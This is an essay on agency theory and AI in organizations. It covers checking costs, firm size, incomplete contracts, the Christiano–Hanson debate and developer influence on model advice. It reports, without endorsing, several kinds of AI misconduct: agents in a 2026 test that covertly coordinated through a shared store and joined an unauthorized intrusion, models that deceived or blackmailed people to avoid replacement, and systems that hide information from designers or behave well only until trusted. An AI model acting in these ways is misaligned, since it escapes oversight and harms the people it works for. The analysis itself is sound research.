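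Checking also costs money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) studies owners who check the work of AI agents, at a cost that rises with the square of how intensively they check. Suppose the same is true of checking staff, and that full checking in the bottom row costs 50. It would recover only 40, so the institution does best to check at 40 percent intensity, which recovers 16 and costs 8. If AI cuts the cost of full checking to 20, full checking becomes the best choice and the net gain rises from 8 to 20. AI can therefore reduce an agency problem just by making audits cheaper, even if its advice is no better.

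Someone still has to check an AI system's work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand. An AI system drafts it in one hour and gets it right 80 percent of the time. A three-hour check catches 90 percent of the bad drafts, which the worker then rewrites. With the check, a report takes 1 + 3 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 10) = 5.8 hours on average, and 2 percent of reports are still wrong. Skipping the check cuts the time to one hour but leaves 20 percent wrong. The institution may badly want the check, but a worker who won't be blamed for mistakes has good reason to skip it.

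### Who controls the checker

Suppose one senior manager is responsible for 30 of the 80 lost through conflict in the bottom row of the table. That manager also runs the checking system and exempts their own division. Checking then prevents half of the remaining 50, so the adviser saves 41 in total instead of 56.

The result could be worse if the owners trust the manager's figures more because a computer has approved them. If this allows the manager's losses to grow from 30 to 55, the extra 25 cancels the gain from checking, and any further growth leaves the institution worse off than it was without checking. Albania faces a similar danger with Diella, because the agency that built it also manages some of the databases it would rely on.

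Giving the owners control solves this problem but can create another. The football cutters in Sialkot expected owners to keep the whole gain from a better die. If workers expect an AI system to report every shortcut they discover, and the owner to cut their pay in response, they may stop looking for shortcuts. To prevent this, owners would have to promise workers a share of the savings, and the workers would have to believe them.

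*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Susan Athey and colleagues showing that people may stop gathering information when an AI system usually makes the decision. An institution might then do better to let people decide, even if the AI predicts more accurately, because the information they gather is worth more than the extra accuracy.

### Firms that could grow without limit

If AI eased both ignorance and conflict, organizations might become much larger. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), distinguishes competence, which is how well workers do tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well they keep working together as their number grows.

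A team's competence depends on its mix of people. Working alone, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the product needs both skills and the weaker one limits it. A writer with the opposite scores also has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. A team of specialists can therefore outperform copies of an AI model that is more capable than the average person.

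In their example, a firm with m workers, competence L and coordination y produces the following amount per worker:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordinating more people, which keeps growing as long as y is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

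The best size is 6 workers when y is 0.75 and 16.5 when y is 0.9, and it grows without limit as y approaches 1. More competent AI raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size, because competence isn't in the formula. Only better coordination makes a larger firm worthwhile. If y is above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and only demand for its product limits its growth.

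The number y combines the two causes of organizational failure. Imas and colleagues say large firms suffer because attention is scarce and details get lost between people, and because people pursue their own goals. Their model works without separating these causes, but a firm has to separate them to decide what to expect from AI. If a firm has a y of 0.75, the two causes simply add up to the missing 0.25, and AI removes only the limits on attention and communication, then the part of the 0.25 caused by conflicting goals remains.

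| Gap due to limited attention | Gap due to conflicting goals | Best size after AI removes the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 34 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.75 |

A firm whose main problem is conflict would hardly grow. Imas and colleagues think AI agents could escape both limits, because copies of one model can pass on everything they know and work toward the same objective. In their earlier survey, *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that most people dislike work, while developers can try to design AI agents that don't want to shirk. But they also warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimizing, and that agents might cheat in ways people can't detect.

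The experiments with AI teams show that copies of one model can still lose important information between them. Imas and colleagues also describe a more alarming case from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to work separately, but they found a shared store of software and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face. The agents organized a large joint effort, but not the one their principals wanted. Better coordination makes a firm more productive only if the agents are also working on what the firm needs.

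Copies of a model can also make the same errors. If their errors are exactly the same, a second copy will catch none of the first one's mistakes, unlike the second manager in Sah's hierarchy. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors could spread through an economy in which many firms use the same agents.

### Instructions with gaps

Even an AI system with no aims of its own can do the wrong thing, because nobody can tell it everything they care about. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but no one can write one for a complicated job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behavior during training.

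Contracts and reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons. Some gaps are cognitive, because the people writing the contract or reward function can't think of every situation or find it too expensive to try. Others are strategic. A company may not mention a gap in a contract because doing so would reveal something the other side could use in the negotiation. Similarly, an advanced AI system might withhold information from its designers to stop them from changing its reward function.

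Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover's contract may also mention only boxes, but law and custom fill the gap. She would walk around the vase because she knows that she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

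They conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would punish. A fixed list of rules would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical supplies for patients who will die without them, the mover should probably hurry and risk the vase. But that may be wrong if the vase is sacred to those patients.

This is a promising way to handle gaps that everyone would fill in the same way, but it is less helpful inside a bad organization. If an agent learned its norms from a lender that routinely tolerated false loan figures, it might conclude that falsifying them was normal. It would need to give more weight to the norms of the wider society, so somebody would have to decide which community's norms take priority.

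*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents have no interests of their own, so the usual reasons for an agent to cheat, such as laziness or empire building, don't apply. Losses come instead from gaps in instructions and information. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved, and one buying supplies may rely on a claim on a seller's website that its principal would have distrusted. Human review and built-in limits can help, but letting an agent do more without approval lowers review costs while allowing more expensive mistakes.

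### Does agency theory predict disaster?

For half a century, economists have studied agents who don't do what their principals want, so their work might show how dangerous advanced AI will be. Two writers disagreed about this in 2019. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could gradually lose control. First, AI will be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Second, training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would be hard to detect, because behaving well in training would be a good way to gain influence.

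The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on agency problems doesn't support predictions of such a disaster. It has not found that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Most models assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet the losses they predict are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and argues that it isn't obvious the child would be better off with less capable ones.

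Carlier and Davidson consulted economists for *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020) and concluded that principal-agent research neither confirms nor refutes Christiano's fears. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents, which are the gains agents make because their principals can't fully monitor them. In his scenario, AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and later use the influence they had built up to do the real damage. Agency models measure the rents but not what agents do with them.

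The models are even less useful for understanding sudden accidents. They nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an AI system doing something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which might not be true of very powerful AI.

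Hanson was not persuaded. He answered that real principals often fail to foresee what their agents will do, that critics can object to any theory's assumptions, and that those who think AI is a special case should show why.

Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent more costly. But the research can't be very reassuring about a situation that researchers have hardly studied. The child ruler is safe only if courts, guards and rival advisers keep any one adviser in check, and Carlier and Davidson note that guards have sometimes killed their kings. Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate. Both conditions fit the July 2026 intrusion well. His framework therefore gives some grounds for concern about large groups of AI agents, even if it doesn't predict a catastrophe.

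*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues for applying agency theory directly to systems in which one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor can't see everything the others have read or understand how they reached their answers, and reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. The paper also cites experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people to avoid being replaced.

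Rauba and colleagues match two kinds of AI deception to standard economic concepts. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is a case of moral hazard, like an employee who shirks when the boss is away. An agent that behaves well only until people trust it with more power is a case of adverse selection, like a used car whose seller hides its faults. Better monitoring helps with moral hazard, and more demanding tests before deployment help with adverse selection.

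The argument about hidden information is convincing for almost any large system of agents. The argument about conflicting goals is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers deliberately threatened an AI model or gave it conflicting goals. Some remedies, such as audits and hard spending limits, don't depend on whether the agents' goals conflict, but rewards work only on an agent that wants something. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages in economic models of such agents, but an agent with hidden goals could use the extra computing power to pursue them.

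### Whom should the AI obey?

So far the principal has mostly been one person or group with one set of aims. In a 2023 comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson objected that a ready-made AI model serves many people with different values. A company's AI system may have to deal with its developer, the company's owners and executives, the staff who use it, and the law.

A model's developer influences its advice before an institution starts using it. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how easily business arguments could change a model's advice. In one of 20 scenarios, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop and find the source. Without such arguments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the more cautious or ethical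 option in all 20 scenarios.

Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. GPT-5 mini switched to favoring the other option in 15 of 60 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. Neither switched in cases about physical safety or honesty. The two models differed most in cases of harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini switched in seven of nine and Claude in one. A company that chooses between these models is partly choosing a policy on such harm, perhaps without realizing it.

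A second test compared a small Llama model before and after its developer, Meta, trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The model had to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Before the training, it put shareholders first 69 percent of the time. Afterward, it put shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers first 42 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. The training changed which group the model favored but did not make it much more even-handed.

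Taejin Park treats this rigidity as a problem for the companies that use the models. The public may see it differently, because people who eat the food don't want an adviser that gives up on safety when profits fall. But a developer that can set such limits for thousands of institutions has a lot of influence, and the institutions can't see or renegotiate its choices.

The institution may not have a single view to give the AI. Its owners, executives and staff may disagree, for example, about whether to sell an old factory, automate it or keep it as it is.

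| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Sell | Automate | Keep |
| Executives | Automate | Keep | Sell |
| Staff | Keep | Sell | Automate |

Two of the three groups prefer selling to automating, two prefer automating to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling. An AI system told to follow the majority would have no stable answer, however much it knew. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general version of this result in 1951. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a consistent decision requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and that such a decision will always conflict with some people's values.

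Institutions already have ways of making that judgment. A board can overrule an executive, an executive can overrule staff, and a court can overrule them all. An AI system should usually respect this order, because the alternatives are to obey whoever is using it or to impose its own view. The law should come first, since it is the only one of these authorities that also represents people outside the institution. But laws can be unclear or unjust, and, as with Robodebt, a case can take years to reach a court that can settle it.

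The hardest cases arise when someone asks the system to hide information from a superior. Suppose an official preparing a plan like Robodebt tells an AI system to draft a Cabinet submission that leaves out the legal advice. If the system obeys, it makes concealment easier, because the official no longer needs a colleague's cooperation. But if it reported every conversation to Cabinet, officials would soon stop telling it anything worth reporting. A reasonable compromise would be for the system to refuse to write a misleading submission and keep a record that an independent auditor could open with good cause.

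Someone must also be responsible when the system gets it wrong. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every AI agent to a person or company that answers for whatever it does. This would give that person or company a strong reason to be careful, but courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. They also discuss making AI agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. In a government agency, that could make it easier for officials to blame the software.

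### Does AI narrow an organization's judgment?

An AI adviser may become popular because it lets people avoid an argument. Taejin Park suggests that managers who can't agree on how to weigh safety against speed, for example, may hand the question to an AI system whose training has already ruled out some of the answers. Its answer then settles a political dispute that looks like a technical one. If this happens often, the managers may lose the ability to resolve disputes themselves and become more dependent on the system's developer. This is only a hypothesis, since Park did not study how organizations change over time.

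Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* (2026) that AI often makes organizations less rational, even when its predictions are accurate. Good judgment includes asking whether a target is worth pursuing and whether a case fits the usual categories. AI systems can discourage these questions because they need measurable targets and produce precise answers that people tend to trust. For example, the designers of one American health care algorithm wrongly used patients' past costs as a measure of how much care they needed. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even though it worked as designed.

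Jemielniak makes an argument and reviews earlier research but does not run a new test, and many of the examples are scoring systems much simpler than today's language models. A manager can ask a current model whether past spending is a good measure of need, and will probably get a sensible answer. People also pursued bad targets long before AI, as the hidden waiting lists at American veterans' hospitals showed. However, the models that Li and colleagues tested committed violations that they usually condemned when asked afterward, so being able to question a target is of little use unless the manager or the model does so in time.

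Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't always improve it. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. But a fact-checker can eventually learn whether a statement was true, while a hospital choosing between shorter waiting times and longer appointments has no correct answer to discover. The people who must live with that choice therefore have a stronger claim to make it.
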